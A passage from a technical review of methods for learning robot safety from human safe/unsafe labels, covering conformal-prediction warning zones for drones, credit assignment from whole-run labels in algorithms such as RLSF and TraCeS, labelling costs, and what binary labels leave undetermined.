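The researchers then repeated the process 20 times, with 25 new crashes each time and 500 test flights. At every setting of ε, the average share of flights that crashed without warning stayed within the limit. The score that used both stop states and safe states gave fewer false alarms than either kind alone. Using only safe states worked badly, because a flight that began in an unfamiliar place could look dangerous for that reason alone.

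The researchers also compared their method with random forests, support vector machines and neural networks, which are standard types of classifier. Their method beat all of them except a random forest adjusted for the imbalance between safe and unsafe examples, which did about as well. To give the classifiers the same kind of guarantee, the researchers had to set aside 10 of the 25 crashes, which left 15 to learn from and raised the lowest possible ε from about 4 to 9 per cent. The nearest-neighbour method's main advantages are therefore that it needs no tuning, doesn't need to set examples aside and produces a zone that people can inspect.

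The gate experiment did use human judgement, from the one author who stopped 45 of 200 flights. Each state was a 50-by-50-pixel colour image, or 7,500 numbers. Two images can differ in thousands of pixels for reasons unrelated to safety, so the researchers first compressed each image to 400 numbers. They compared four methods. Two were versions of principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in a set of images. The others were a small neural network trained on the safe flights and CLIP, a large image model that other researchers had already trained.

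In each of 20 trials, the researchers built the alarm from 30 stopped and 100 safe flights chosen at random, then tested it on the remaining 15 stopped and 55 safe flights. The average miss rate stayed below ε with all four kinds of compression. The two versions of principal component analysis gave the fewest false alarms. The researchers suggest that the neural network had too little data, and that CLIP's general-purpose description of an image suited this task less well. Checking an image took between 0.4 and 24 milliseconds, fast enough to use in flight.

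The 20 trials reused the same 45 stops, all from one person, one room and one policy. They show that the alarm can reproduce this author's judgements on more flights of the same kind, but not whether it would work at another gate.

The system can also report a "p-value", the lowest ε at which the alarm would stay silent, which rises and falls during the flight. In the basic version of the drift example, a drift of 0.4 metres has a p-value of 0.4, so it sets off the alarm when ε is 20 per cent but not when it is 40 per cent. A drift of 1.1 metres, between two stop states, has a p-value of 1. In one of the test flights at the gate, the p-value rose as the drone began to fly over the gate instead of through it.

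This number measures how typical the current state is of past stops, not the probability that the robot is unsafe. A value of 0.4 means that the state is at least as close to the stored stops as some of those stops are to one another. The number does not account for how rare unsafe runs are.

### Steering away from the warning zone

An alarm can also make a robot change course. Feldman and colleagues checked the drone's 20-step plan against the warning zone. If any planned state fell inside the zone, the drone switched to a backup mode and steered towards the nearest recorded safe flight, treating the zone as an obstacle. It returned to its normal policy once it had reached that flight and the predicted danger had passed, or after a time limit.

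They tested this on the drone with the four hidden obstacles, using 25 crashes, ε at 10 per cent and 50 flights for each method:

| Method | What the drone does | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | Flies to the goal without knowing about the obstacles | 52% |
| Backup mode | Joins a recorded safe flight when its plan enters the zone | 14% |
| Penalty | Keeps its policy but pays a moderate cost for entering the zone | 30% |
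| Near-ban | Keeps its policy but pays a very high cost for entering the zone | 32% |
| Safety critic | Switches to the actions that a learned risk model rates as safest | 50% |

Almost banning the drone from the zone works poorly because the zone covers the places where the old policy crashed. A drone that always avoids the zone flies differently and crashes in new places outside it. In the test, these crashes clustered around the corners of the obstacles. In backup mode, the drone flies exactly as before until the alarm goes off, so the alarm keeps working on the kind of flight it was trained on.

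The comparison put the safety critic at a disadvantage. Its inventors trained it on several hundred failures and then improved it through further practice, but here it was trained on only 25 failures, with no further practice. The result shows that the critic does badly with so little data, which is the situation the researchers had in mind.

With only 50 flights, the true collision rate in backup mode could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 26 per cent. A larger test, with 20 new datasets and 500 flights at each of ten settings, supports the general finding. Lowering ε steadily reduced collisions in backup mode and made little or no difference to the other methods.

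Conformal prediction doesn't guarantee any particular collision rate after such a change. The researchers estimate the rate as 52 per cent × ε, a rule of thumb that assumes the drone almost never crashes once warned. With ε at 10 per cent, this gives about 5 per cent, compared with the 14 per cent in the table. The collision rates averaged over the larger test were close to the prediction.

For real flights, the researchers started with a policy that already avoided obstacles to some extent and used human labels to make it more cautious. One author had stopped 52 of 100 simulated flights near a table, a ladder and the gate. To cut the unsafe share from 52 to 5 per cent, the researchers set ε at 0.05 / 0.52, or about 0.096. The resulting zone covered the main obstacles and extended in front of them, because the author had stopped flights before they got too close.

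They then flew the modified drone 30 times, five times on each of six routes. It passed higher above the table than the original policy did in simulation, didn't get stuck near the gate and went around the ladder. The p-value stayed below the threshold most of the time but sometimes exceeded it, which hadn't happened in the simulated flights. On one flight, the p-value rose sharply as the drone started towards the middle of the ladder before turning away.

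These 30 flights show that a zone learned from simulated video can guide a real drone. They are weaker evidence of how much safer the drone became, because the researchers flew only the modified policy in the real room and had no labeller judge the flights.

### When conditions change

The guarantee no longer holds in full if future stop states come from a different source, for example because the policy, the room or the labeller's standard has changed. In the drift example, a labeller who becomes stricter and starts to stop flights at 0.4 metres will want warnings outside the zone.

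How much the alarm can lose depends on the total variation distance d between the old and new stop states. This is the largest difference between the two in how probable any event is. It is 0 if nothing has changed, and 1 if the old and new stop states have nothing in common. Coverage, the share of future stops that the alarm catches on average, then satisfies:

coverage ≥ 1 − ε − [N / (N + 1)] × (2d − d²)

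Feldman and colleagues print this formula with "≤", but their proof gives "≥", as does the theorem they build on, from *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022). With "≤", the formula would guarantee no minimum coverage.

In the worst case, with 25 stop states and ε at 5 per cent, a small change of d = 0.1 could raise the miss rate to 23 per cent, and a change of d = 0.5 could raise it to 77 per cent. A change may also do no harm or even reduce misses, and Barber and colleagues note that nobody can predict which will happen without knowing more about the change.

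Only changes in the stop states affect the alarm. If the drone starts further from the obstacles but still gets into trouble in the same places, the alarm works as before.

An experiment with the hidden obstacles shows which changes do the most damage. Feldman and colleagues varied how often flights began on each side of the room, which changed the obstacles the drone tended to hit. They built alarms from three sets of flights, with none, a quarter or half starting on the upper side, and tested each alarm on five different mixes of starting sides.

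When the examples included crashes on both sides, the miss rate stayed close to 5 per cent whatever the mix. This was much better than the formula's worst case. If the share of crashes on the upper side goes from a quarter to a half, d is at most 0.25, and the formula allows a miss rate as high as 47 per cent. But when the examples included no crashes on the upper side, misses rose steeply as such crashes became more common, and came fairly close to the worst case. The examples therefore need to include rare kinds of failure, though the proportions don't have to be exactly right.

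A team can look for changes by tracking the p-values of new stops, which should be spread evenly if nothing has changed. It can also compare two people's stops in a similar way before combining them. If conditions change gradually, Barber and colleagues show how to give recent examples more weight, but this leaves fewer effective examples, much like starting with a smaller dataset.

Another option is to leave out information that is likely to change. An alarm based only on the drone's position isn't affected if the drone flies faster than before, but it can't distinguish a slow approach to the table from a fast one, so it may give more false alarms.

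The researchers also acknowledge that the method assumes unsafe states stay the same, so it can't account for people walking through the room. An alarm trained to avoid one table by its coordinates won't recognise a second table. To address this, they suggest describing obstacles from the drone's point of view, so that the drone could learn to avoid flying under any table.

### Later warning systems

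Members of the same group have since worked on earlier warnings. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) describes an alarm for test pilots flying aircraft whose exact handling is still unknown. The alarm uses the three latest readings to predict the aircraft's state a quarter of a second ahead, then compares that prediction with stored examples. In simulations with 50 unsafe flights per dataset, it kept the average miss rate within the chosen limit. Without the prediction step, it raised more false alarms on safe flights.

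These labels came from a script that labelled a flight unsafe when sideways acceleration reached 0.5 g, half the acceleration due to gravity. The learned alarm could therefore be compared with one that applied this rule directly to the predicted state. The rule-based alarm gave fewer false alarms, so where someone can write down the limit, applying it directly is better than learning from labels.

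Calibration can't supply information that the sensors lack. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot arm tip an opaque bottle that might contain rice. In 50 trials with a full bottle, a model that predicted the outcome from camera images put the chance of a spill below 20 per cent for over half of the movements that caused one. A model that also had a touch sensor made this mistake only once. Conformal calibration made the camera-only robot safer but more cautious. When a full bottle and an empty one look the same, the robot can avoid spills only by treating more empty bottles as full.

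Several recent warning systems limit false alarms rather than missed failures. They set their threshold from successful runs, so that only a chosen share of successes will trigger a warning. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) takes this approach, which suits teams that have many successful runs and few failures but doesn't guarantee how many failures the system will catch. The guarantee in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) is further limited to successful runs in familiar conditions, so performance elsewhere has to be tested by experiment.

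Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tried to prepare such an alarm for unfamiliar conditions. They added objects to the scene or reworded the robot's instructions, reran the policy, and included the new runs when training and calibrating the alarm. Their labels recorded whether the robot completed its task, so the alarm predicts task failure rather than danger as such.

Each alarm's score is its F1, which combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of failures caught, and has a maximum of 1. The added runs improved the average score in all four settings. On a real robot arm running the policy π0, it rose from 0.41 to 0.54. But an alarm that flagged every run would have scored 0.73 there, because about 58 per cent of the runs failed. In the other three settings, the improved alarm scored higher than one that flagged every run.

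Other members of the Stanford group estimate risk on a continuous scale instead of using yes-or-no labels (Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues, 2025, *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*). Their method combines seven short videos of a person moving objects safely with a language model's ratings of which objects are dangerous together, and it requires no unsafe examples. But the scores are meaningful only relative to each other, for example in rating a knife near a hand as riskier than a cup near a hand, so a team that wanted an alarm would still have to decide what score should trigger it.

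## When a whole clip is called unsafe, which moment was to blame?

The drone labeller marked the moment at which each flight became unsafe, so the warning system could learn from that moment directly. But robot datasets typically record only one verdict for the whole run, according to *FailureSpot* (2026), which tests ways of detecting failures in robot policies. To learn from that verdict, an algorithm has to work out which moments caused it, a problem called credit assignment.

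Suppose a clip of the robot waiter has 500 steps, and the labeller calls it unsafe if any step is unsafe. A "safe" label then means that all 500 steps were acceptable, while an "unsafe" label means only that at least one was not. The other 499 may have been harmless, such as the waiter crossing an empty floor.

### Giving every step its clip's label

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) addressed this problem with an algorithm called RLSF. The robot practises, an evaluator labels some of its runs, and the algorithm updates its estimate of which states are unsafe. The robot then learns to avoid those states, and the cycle repeats.

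A clip is safe only if every step in it is safe. If p₁ is the probability that the first step is safe, p₂ the probability for the second, and so on, then:

probability that the clip is safe = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

An algorithm could adjust these probabilities until the products match the labels, but on long clips the product is close to zero. If each step is given a 99 per cent chance of being safe, a 500-step clip has less than a 1 per cent chance of being safe, and a 1,000-step clip has about 1 in 23,000. When the labeller calls such a clip unsafe, the algorithm has already predicted this without identifying any dangerous step, so it learns almost nothing from the label. When Chirra and colleagues tried this form of training, the corrections either vanished or became too large to use.

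RLSF instead gives every step the label of its clip. Unsafe clips usually contain some harmless steps, so some labels are wrong, but the problem becomes ordinary classification. If harmless steps also appear in enough safe clips, their correct labels there should outweigh the wrong ones.

The resulting estimate is simple. Suppose a state appears g times in safe clips and b times in unsafe ones. The algorithm looks for the probability p that best fits these labels, which means maximising:

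g × log(p) + b × log(1 − p)

At the maximum, g/p equals b/(1 − p), so:

p = g / (g + b)

The estimate is therefore the share of the state's appearances that are in safe clips. RLSF classes a state as unsafe if this share is below one half.

Suppose the waiter pauses at the kitchen door in 80 clips. The pause is harmless, but 50 of the clips are labelled unsafe because the waiter later passes too close to a guest. The other 30 are labelled safe, so the pause scores 30/80, or 0.375, and RLSF wrongly classes it as unsafe.

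This will happen to anything that appears in every clip if more than half of the clips are unsafe. For example, the drone with hidden obstacles crashed in 52 per cent of its flights, so with only whole-flight labels, a state that occurred in every flight would score 0.48 and count as unsafe. Adding more safe clips would correct the error. Using shorter clips would too, because a harmless step would then share its clip with fewer other steps.

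### Why correct labels make the errors cautious

If the labels are correct, a dangerous state never appears in a safe clip, so it always scores 0. RLSF therefore never classifies a dangerous state as safe, though it can classify a harmless one as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues proved that a policy that stays within its safety limit by RLSF's count also stays within it by the true count. The proof assumes that every state has appeared in the labelled data. In practice, a neural network makes the estimates and can be wrong about states missing from that data.

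Too much caution can also persist, because a policy that avoids the kitchen door will never produce the clips that would show the door is safe. If the algorithm instead underestimates a danger, the policy will encounter it and the evaluator can correct the mistake. Keeping old labels helped, and policies became overly cautious when the algorithm retained only about two rounds of data.

The assurance no longer holds once labellers miss dangers. Suppose a brief collision appears in 60 clips that contain no other hazard, and the labeller overlooks it in 40 of them. The collision's score is 40/60, or 0.67, so RLSF classes it as safe. When the clips contain no other hazard, the score equals the labeller's miss rate, so RLSF classes a danger as safe if the labeller misses it more than half the time. Labellers could easily miss light contacts or rare hazards that often, and labelling more clips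 would not help.

Chirra and colleagues did not face this problem because their labels came from a script with access to the true rule. On seven of 11 benchmark tasks, RLSF came within about 80 per cent of the best result from an algorithm that was given the rule. All 11 tasks used simulated robots. The researchers acknowledge that real feedback is often noisy and that the method needs testing with people.

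Whole-run labels were also not enough for three families of tasks, so the script labelled every step in those. Two of them, Goal and Push, involve small obstacles that the robot touches only briefly. When the researchers tried longer segments in a Goal task, RLSF overestimated the danger much more and performance fell. The third was driving, where an untrained policy is so unsafe that almost every long segment would have been labelled unsafe.

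In one Goal task, the script labelled about 7,900 runs of 1,000 steps each, or 7.9 million steps. A person labelling one step per second without a break would need 91 days.

### Finding where a run stopped being safe

Low, Gong and Kumar (2026) returned to multiplying probabilities in *TraCeS*. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, Low and Kumar (2024) had already trained a model to judge how parts of a run contribute to its safety label, because the current state alone may not show whether the run is safe.

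The new method, also called TraCeS, assumes that once a run has become unsafe, it stays unsafe whatever the robot does next. This clearly holds for a broken glass. When a robot waiter comes too close and then backs away, the assumption holds only if the labeller counts the run as unsafe from then on.

The method estimates the probability that the run has not yet violated the rule after each step. It then divides each probability by the one before, which gives a factor between 0 and 1 for each step. Multiplying the factors gives the probability for the whole run. Suppose the estimates for a four-step run are:

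| Step | Probability of no violation yet | Factor for this step | Cost of this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Step 3 gets nearly all the blame. The run is probably unsafe by step 4, but that step gets very little blame because it makes things only slightly worse. Each step's cost is the negative natural logarithm of its factor, which turns the product of factors into a sum of costs that existing algorithms can use to train a policy.

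One low factor is enough to explain an unsafe verdict, so TraCeS doesn't have to give every step a low factor. A low factor for the pause at the kitchen door would contradict the 30 safe clips that contain it, while a low factor for a close pass can explain the 50 unsafe ones. The method limits how small any factor can be, which keeps the product from shrinking towards zero on long runs. Its neural network also keeps a summary of the run so far, so the same step can get a different factor depending on what came before.

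The team chooses what share of runs should be acceptable, 90 per cent in the main experiments. TraCeS then requires the average total cost per run to be no more than −log(0.9), or about 0.105. This limit is stricter than it needs to be to meet the target. If 95 runs out of 100 each had a probability of 1 of being acceptable and the other five had 0.01, the average probability would be about 95 per cent, above the target. But the average cost would be 0.23, so the policy would have to become more cautious.

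Labels at checkpoints make it easier to locate the violation. With a single unsafe verdict on a 1,000-step run, the violation could be at any step. If the labeller instead says that the run was safe up to step 20 but unsafe by step 40, the first violation happened between steps 21 and 40. The first 20 factors must multiply to nearly 1, so none can be low, and the drop has to come in the next 20.

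### Which clips to label

Labelling every practice run would take too long, so both methods choose which runs to show the labeller. RLSF selects runs that contain enough states unlike those already labelled. As the policy stabilises, fewer runs qualify, so the labeller has fewer to judge. In one comparison, this approach worked better with about 1,950 labelled runs than random or uncertainty-based selection did with 2,000.

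TraCeS selects runs for labelling where the uncertainty in its cost estimate is largest relative to the estimate itself. Low and colleagues compared this with random selection on 12 simulated tasks, using 1,000 labelled runs each time. The average cost stayed within the safety limit on all 12 tasks when they used the uncertain runs, but exceeded it on two when they selected runs at random. On the other ten, random selection sometimes kept the cost further below the limit.

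Uncertain clips are no harder than others for a scripted labeller, but they may be harder for a person, because they could include the borderline passes on which the restaurant guest has no firm view. Choosing these clips could therefore reduce the number of labels needed but make the average label less reliable.

### Results with scripted labels

In the main tests of TraCeS, a script labelled a run unsafe once the robot had spent more than 25 steps breaking a rule, such as a speed limit or a boundary. A run labelled safe could therefore include up to 25 steps of rule-breaking. TraCeS did not receive the rule or the 25-step limit.

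With TraCeS, the average number of violating steps stayed below 25 on all 12 tasks. A simpler method, which had to estimate a score for how unsafe each step was and a limit on the total, achieved this on only five. RLSF, which was given the limit, achieved it on seven of the eight tasks its software could run. TraCeS earned a higher reward than RLSF on six of those eight.

However, Low and colleagues report the average, not the share of runs that stayed within the limit. On one task the average was 24.7, but many runs could still have gone over.

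TraCeS needed between about 2,600 and 8,800 labelled runs per task, compared with 6,000 or 12,000 for the simpler method. Those figures exclude the labelled runs used to prepare the model. With 1,000 labelled runs, TraCeS still met the limit on all 12 tasks, though usually with a lower reward. In another test, it met the limit on four tasks without any preparation.

A "labelled run" also contains more than one label. The script gave a verdict every 20 steps on eight of the tasks and every five steps on the other four. A full 1,000-step run therefore had 50 verdicts, and 1,000 such runs had 50,000. The table shows what happened to the average number of violating steps, which should be no more than 25, when the script gave fewer verdicts per run:

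| Simulated robot | Every 20 steps | Every 40 steps | Every 100 steps | End of run only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 14.3 | 14.0 | 16.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 21.3 | 28.3 | 22.6 | 50.8 |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 24.5 | 26.3 | Not tested |
| Walker2d | 22.6 | 29.6 | 28.0 | Not tested |

The first three columns use 1,000 labelled runs and the last uses 5,000. Ant did equally well with one verdict per run, but HalfCheetah reached twice the limit, even with five times as many runs. A team can't tell in advance which kind of task it has, so it would need to try a few spacings.

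Low and colleagues also found that the costs TraCeS learned tended to peak around the step at which the robot used up its allowance of 25 violations. The script's rule treated the earlier violations as just as bad as the one that crossed the limit, so the learned costs do not necessarily match the true ones.

### Noisy labels and one human labeller

To imitate labelling mistakes, Low and colleagues reversed some of the checkpoint labels at random and trained four robots on 1,000 labelled runs each. They conclude that TraCeS withstands moderate noise, but the results are mixed. With 5 per cent of labels reversed, Hopper's average rose from 18.0 to 33.9 violating steps, while the other three robots stayed within the limit. With 20 per cent reversed, three of the four exceeded it, two of them only slightly. One of the three also lost more than a third of its reward.

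If the script reverses one verdict out of 50, the verdicts before and after it still show roughly when the run became unsafe. But a person who overlooks a violation at step 30 will give the wrong answer at step 40 and at all 48 checkpoints after it. The tests also kept the labeller's standard fixed, and the researchers acknowledge that further adjustments might be needed if it drifts.

The human study was much smaller. It used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, whose only task was to stay on its feet for 150 steps. An annotator watched each run and labelled it a violation if the robot fell. Each method had three training attempts from different random starting points, with 100 labelled runs per attempt. The annotator then judged ten new runs from each attempt without knowing which method had produced them.

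| Method | Runs without a fall | Standard deviation across attempts | Runs without a fall in each attempt, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraCeS | 66.7% | 17.0 | 5, 6 and 9 |
| RLSF | 50.0% | 8.2 | 4, 5 and 6 |
| Simpler method | 33.3% | 26.2 | 1, 2 and 7 |

The last column is calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, and no other counts fit them. TraCeS did best on average, but most of its lead over RLSF comes from one good attempt, so the results don't establish which method is better. The experiment does show that TraCeS can learn something from a person's verdicts on whole runs. But a fall is easy to see and leaves little room for opinion, so the experiment doesn't show how well TraCeS would work with near misses or a personal sense of safety.

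### Learning without assigning blame

*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* trains a policy directly on recorded segments, without estimating how unsafe each step was. Training makes the actions in safe segments more likely and those in unsafe segments less likely. It also uses pairwise preferences to teach the policy the task itself.

Training a policy without a cost model removes one source of error, because a policy can exploit a cost model's mistakes. But a harmless action in an unsafe segment still counts against the policy unless it also appears in enough safe segments.

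The labels also need careful interpretation. In the simulated tests, a script reduced the safety limit in proportion to the segment's length. If a 1,000-step run is allowed 25 violations, a 100-step segment is allowed only 2.5, so a segment with three violations is labelled unsafe even if the rest of the run has none.

In a small driving test with human labels, evaluators judged 85 per cent of this method's runs safe, compared with 63 per cent for a method that first learned separate models of reward and cost.

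### What more precise labels cost

No study here timed people giving the same robot videos whole-clip verdicts, checkpoint labels and stop labels. The closest evidence comes from research on recognising human actions in video. Yoshida, Shibata and colleagues (2024), in *Action-Agnostic Point-Level Supervision for Temporal Action Detection*, timed eight workers, and Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *SF-Net*, timed four. Both used a set of kitchen videos called GTEA. The table gives the seconds of work per minute of video:

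| What the annotator recorded | Yoshida and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions occur in the video | 56 | 45 |
| The action at one frame every 30 seconds | 32 | Not tested |
| The action at one frame every 10 seconds | 65 | Not tested |
| The action at one frame every 3 seconds | 119 | Not tested |
| One moment in each action | 182 | 50 |
| The start and end of each action | 269 | 300 |

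The first row resembles a whole-clip verdict, the rows with regular frames resemble checkpoints, and marking one moment resembles a stop label. The time to mark a moment is more than three times as long in one study as in the other. Yoshida and colleagues caution that such times depend on the software and instructions, and recommend using them only to compare types of label.

Labelling times would also be different for robot safety. The kitchen videos contain many actions to mark, while a stop label needs only one mark, and the labeller can stop watching after making it. Checkpoints would probably take longer than the table suggests, because the labeller has to watch everything up to each one to judge whether the robot has violated a rule yet, whereas someone naming the action in a frame can skip most of the video.

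These labels also have limited precision. In *A Generalized & Robust Framework For Timestamp Supervision in Temporal Action Segmentation* (2022), different people marked the start of the same action with a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds. If robot labellers vary as much, checkpoints half a second apart would add work but little information.

A whole-clip label is enough to score a finished policy, because nobody needs to know which moment was unsafe. It can also be enough for training if the clips are short, or if the team has many runs and a good share of them are safe.

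A stop label is usually worth the extra effort when the run goes wrong at a visible moment. If violations can't be undone, that one mark also supplies all the checkpoint labels, since every checkpoint before it is safe and every one after it is violated. Stop labels are especially useful when unsafe runs are scarce, as with the few dozen stopped flights behind the drone alarm.

Checkpoints make more sense when there is no single bad moment. If a robot waiter keeps hovering near a guest, the guest may not be able to say exactly when it became unacceptable, but could say it was fine after one minute and too much after three.

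Labellers may need training for any of these formats. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026), annotators judged whether a self-driving car's planned path added threats compared with an expert's path. Two of the researchers gave noisier labels at first, especially in ambiguous cases. Worked examples then clarified when to count a plausible future risk.

Several teams now use AI models to mark the moment instead. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) used Gemini 3.5 Flash to estimate when a failed run went wrong from the whole video, then to pick a single frame from a slowed-down clip around that time. The target was the earliest point at which the responsible mistake becomes apparent or, if there was no single mistake, the point at which a human operator would take over.

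Other projects define the moment differently. *FailureSpot* marks a robot as failing once it stops making meaningful progress, while *WorldGuide* (2026) asks a vision-language model for the earliest failed grasp, placement or other movement. All three projects are about task failure, so a clip in which a robot carries a dumbbell too low over a pair of glasses but puts it down in the right place would have no failure time.

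*WorldGuide* also instructs the model to give a time to a tenth of a second, and to give its best estimate if the moment is somewhat ambiguous. An uncertain guess therefore looks as precise as a clear observation. A team that wants to use these times as stop labels should have people mark some of the same videos, and treat the typical gap between their times and the model's as the label's real precision.

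## What do safe/unsafe labels leave undetermined?

Even a stop label on exactly the right frame doesn't show why the labeller stopped the robot there, how bad the violation was, or how the labeller would judge a situation that never came up. More labels would answer some of these questions but not all, because people with different safety preferences can give exactly the same labels, however many a team collects. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine it.

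### Different preferences behind the same labels

Suppose a restaurant guest watches clips of a robot waiter, feels some risk, r, during each one, and labels the clip "unsafe" whenever r is above a personal threshold, t. Applying any order-preserving function g, such as doubling, to both numbers leaves every label unchanged, because g(r) is above g(t) exactly when r is above t. The labels therefore can't show how large a risk is or how far it lies above the threshold. They also can't show which of two unsafe clips is worse, because swapping their risks would leave both above the threshold.

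Suppose two guests, Ana and Ben, both call a pass unsafe if it is closer than 0.8 metres. They differ in how much longer they would wait for their food to avoid such a pass:

| Passing distance | Label from both guests | Extra wait Ana would accept | Extra wait Ben would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | Safe | None | None |
| 0.7 m | Unsafe | 5 seconds | 1 minute |
| 0.5 m | Unsafe | 10 seconds | 10 minutes |

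If the robot could avoid a 0.7-metre pass by taking a 20-second detour, Ben would want the detour and Ana would not. No number of safe/unsafe labels would reveal this difference.

*Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) describes the same problem in economics. Yes-or-no answers show what share of cases lies on each side of a threshold, but not where the average lies. Suppose 60 per cent of passes are one point below the threshold for both guests, and the rest are one point above it for Ana and five points above it for Ben. Both guests call 40 per cent of passes unsafe, but the average pass is 0.2 points below Ana's threshold and 1.4 points above Ben's.

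Response times can recover some of the missing information, because people tend to answer faster when a case is far from their threshold. But Benkert and colleagues warn that some people generally answer faster than others, and some questions are harder. With video, response times would also depend on when the danger appears on screen.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that pairwise preferences can reveal more when labellers sometimes make mistakes. Error-free comparisons show only the order in which a labeller ranks the recordings. If mistakes are more common on close calls, and their frequency follows a known formula, then how often the labeller gives each answer also shows how strongly they prefer one recording to the other.

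The same idea works for safety labels, with the same weakness. Suppose a guest calls one pass unsafe 90 per cent of the time and another 99 per cent of the time. If risk is linked to these frequencies by a logistic curve, the second pass is 2.1 times as far above the threshold as the first. With a curve based on the normal distribution, it is 1.8 times as far. The labels for these two passes can't show which curve is right. The method also fails for obvious cases. A guest would always call both a bump on the elbow and hot soup in the lap "unsafe", so the frequencies can't show how much riskier the soup is.

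A model trained on yes-or-no labels may give each clip a risk score, but the labels don't determine the scale of that score, so the model's designers choose it. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Maximum Score Problem* (2024), which studies yes-or-no choices under minimal assumptions, sets the scale by convention for this reason. In RLSF, the algorithm that learns from whole-clip labels, Chirra and colleagues allow each step a cost of only 0 or 1, so the bump and the soup count equally. Low and colleagues let the cost vary in TraCeS, but describe it as a substitute useful for control, not a recovery of the true cost.

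### Speed, distance or soup

Labels also don't show which feature of a clip led to the verdict. Suppose a guest has labelled four passes:

| Distance | Speed | Load | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m | 1.2 m/s | Hot soup | Unsafe |
| 0.5 m | 1.1 m/s | Hot soup | Unsafe |
| 1.2 m | 0.5 m/s | Bread | Safe |
| 1.5 m | 0.4 m/s | Bread | Safe |

The rules "unsafe if closer than 0.8 metres" and "unsafe if faster than 0.8 metres per second" both fit all four labels. The guest may instead object only to the soup. If each pass is either close or distant, fast or slow, and with soup or bread, there are eight kinds of pass, and these clips show only two. A rule could label each of the other six safe or unsafe, so 2⁶ = 64 different rules fit the data.

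Labelling one clip of a slow, close pass with bread would show whether distance alone is enough to make a pass unsafe, which a hundred more clips like these would not. But the robot may never make such a pass if its policy always speeds up on the short route between tables.

Even a rule that fits every clip may fail in new surroundings. Skalse and colleagues show that for many kinds of feedback, a learned reward can match the true one perfectly in training yet be almost arbitrary wherever actions have different effects. For example, a guest may label a robot safe when it brakes one metre away on a dry floor. That label doesn't show whether the guest would still call the robot safe if it braked at the same point on a wet floor and slid.

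Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most methods pick one of the rules that fit the data and act as if it were correct. They propose keeping all of them and choosing the action whose worst possible result is least bad. The earlier labeller called 1.8 metres safe and 0.6 metres unsafe, so the limit could be anywhere in between. If passing too close and passing too far away are equally bad per metre, the robot should pass at 1.2 metres, where it can be wrong by at most 0.6 metres. If passing too close is five times as bad, it should pass at 1.6 metres. The labels don't contain that factor of five, so the team has to get it from somewhere else.

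### Asking only about disputed cases

Bennett and colleagues designed SABRE, the algorithm that makes its queries between runs, to narrow down the rules that still fit the labels. Many rules fit at first because yes-or-no labels leave everything between the nearest safe and unsafe examples uncertain. Scores on a linear scale, even noisy ones, would leave only a narrow band uncertain.

SABRE works as follows:

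1. Keep every candidate rule that fits all the answers so far.
2. Allow the robot only those policies that all these rules class as safe, plus a fallback known to be safe.
3. Within these limits, train the robot to reach situations where the rules disagree about some action.
4. After a batch of runs, ask the labeller about the disputed actions in those situations, and drop every rule that an answer contradicts.
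5. Repeat, then train the robot on its real task, still using only policies that all the remaining rules class as safe.

A vacuuming robot might drive up to a rug, stop there, and later ask a labeller whether it would have been safe to continue. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) describes the problem this avoids: a robot can't safely find out which actions are catastrophic by trying them. But the labeller has to predict what would have happened on the rug, which is harder than judging a recording of what did happen.

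With a simpler algorithm, the robot would work on the real task from the start and ask whenever it was unsure. Bennett and colleagues rejected this because the robot might rarely visit disputed situations, so there would be no guarantee that the disagreement shrinks.

Under its assumptions, SABRE keeps the robot safe while it learns and, with high probability, ends with a policy within a chosen margin ε of the best safe one. The number of runs grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, but the number of labels grows only with log(1/ε), leaving aside slower-growing terms. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore takes at least 100 times as many runs but only about three times as many labels.

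The researchers tested SABRE on a small simulated task with five steps per run and a simulated labeller. Across 7,000 runs, it took no unsafe actions, and its final reward was close to that of a standard algorithm that ignored safety. It needed labels for about 0.2 per cent of the state-action pairs it encountered.

A single labelling mistake can break the safety guarantee. Suppose a guest's true limit is 0.8 metres, but the guest once mistakenly labels a pass at 0.7 metres safe. SABRE drops every rule with a limit above 0.7 metres, including the correct one. It then treats passes between 0.7 and 0.8 metres as safe and never requests another label for them. The guarantee requires the correct rule to be among the candidates and a safe fallback to exist, which Bennett and colleagues call a major limitation.

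### Later guarantees and their price

Even if every label so far was "safe", there may be no safe action left. *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto, 2024) gives the example of a car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour one metre from a brick wall. The paper's algorithm, LoBiSaRL, therefore accounts for whether safe actions will remain available until the end of the run.

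It also tolerates random labelling errors, but it needs other assumptions. The team must know which features determine safety and what kind of curve links them to the labels. Similar situations must have similar features, and the team must already have a cautious policy that changes the robot's situation only slowly, such as driving at a low constant speed. Under these assumptions, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

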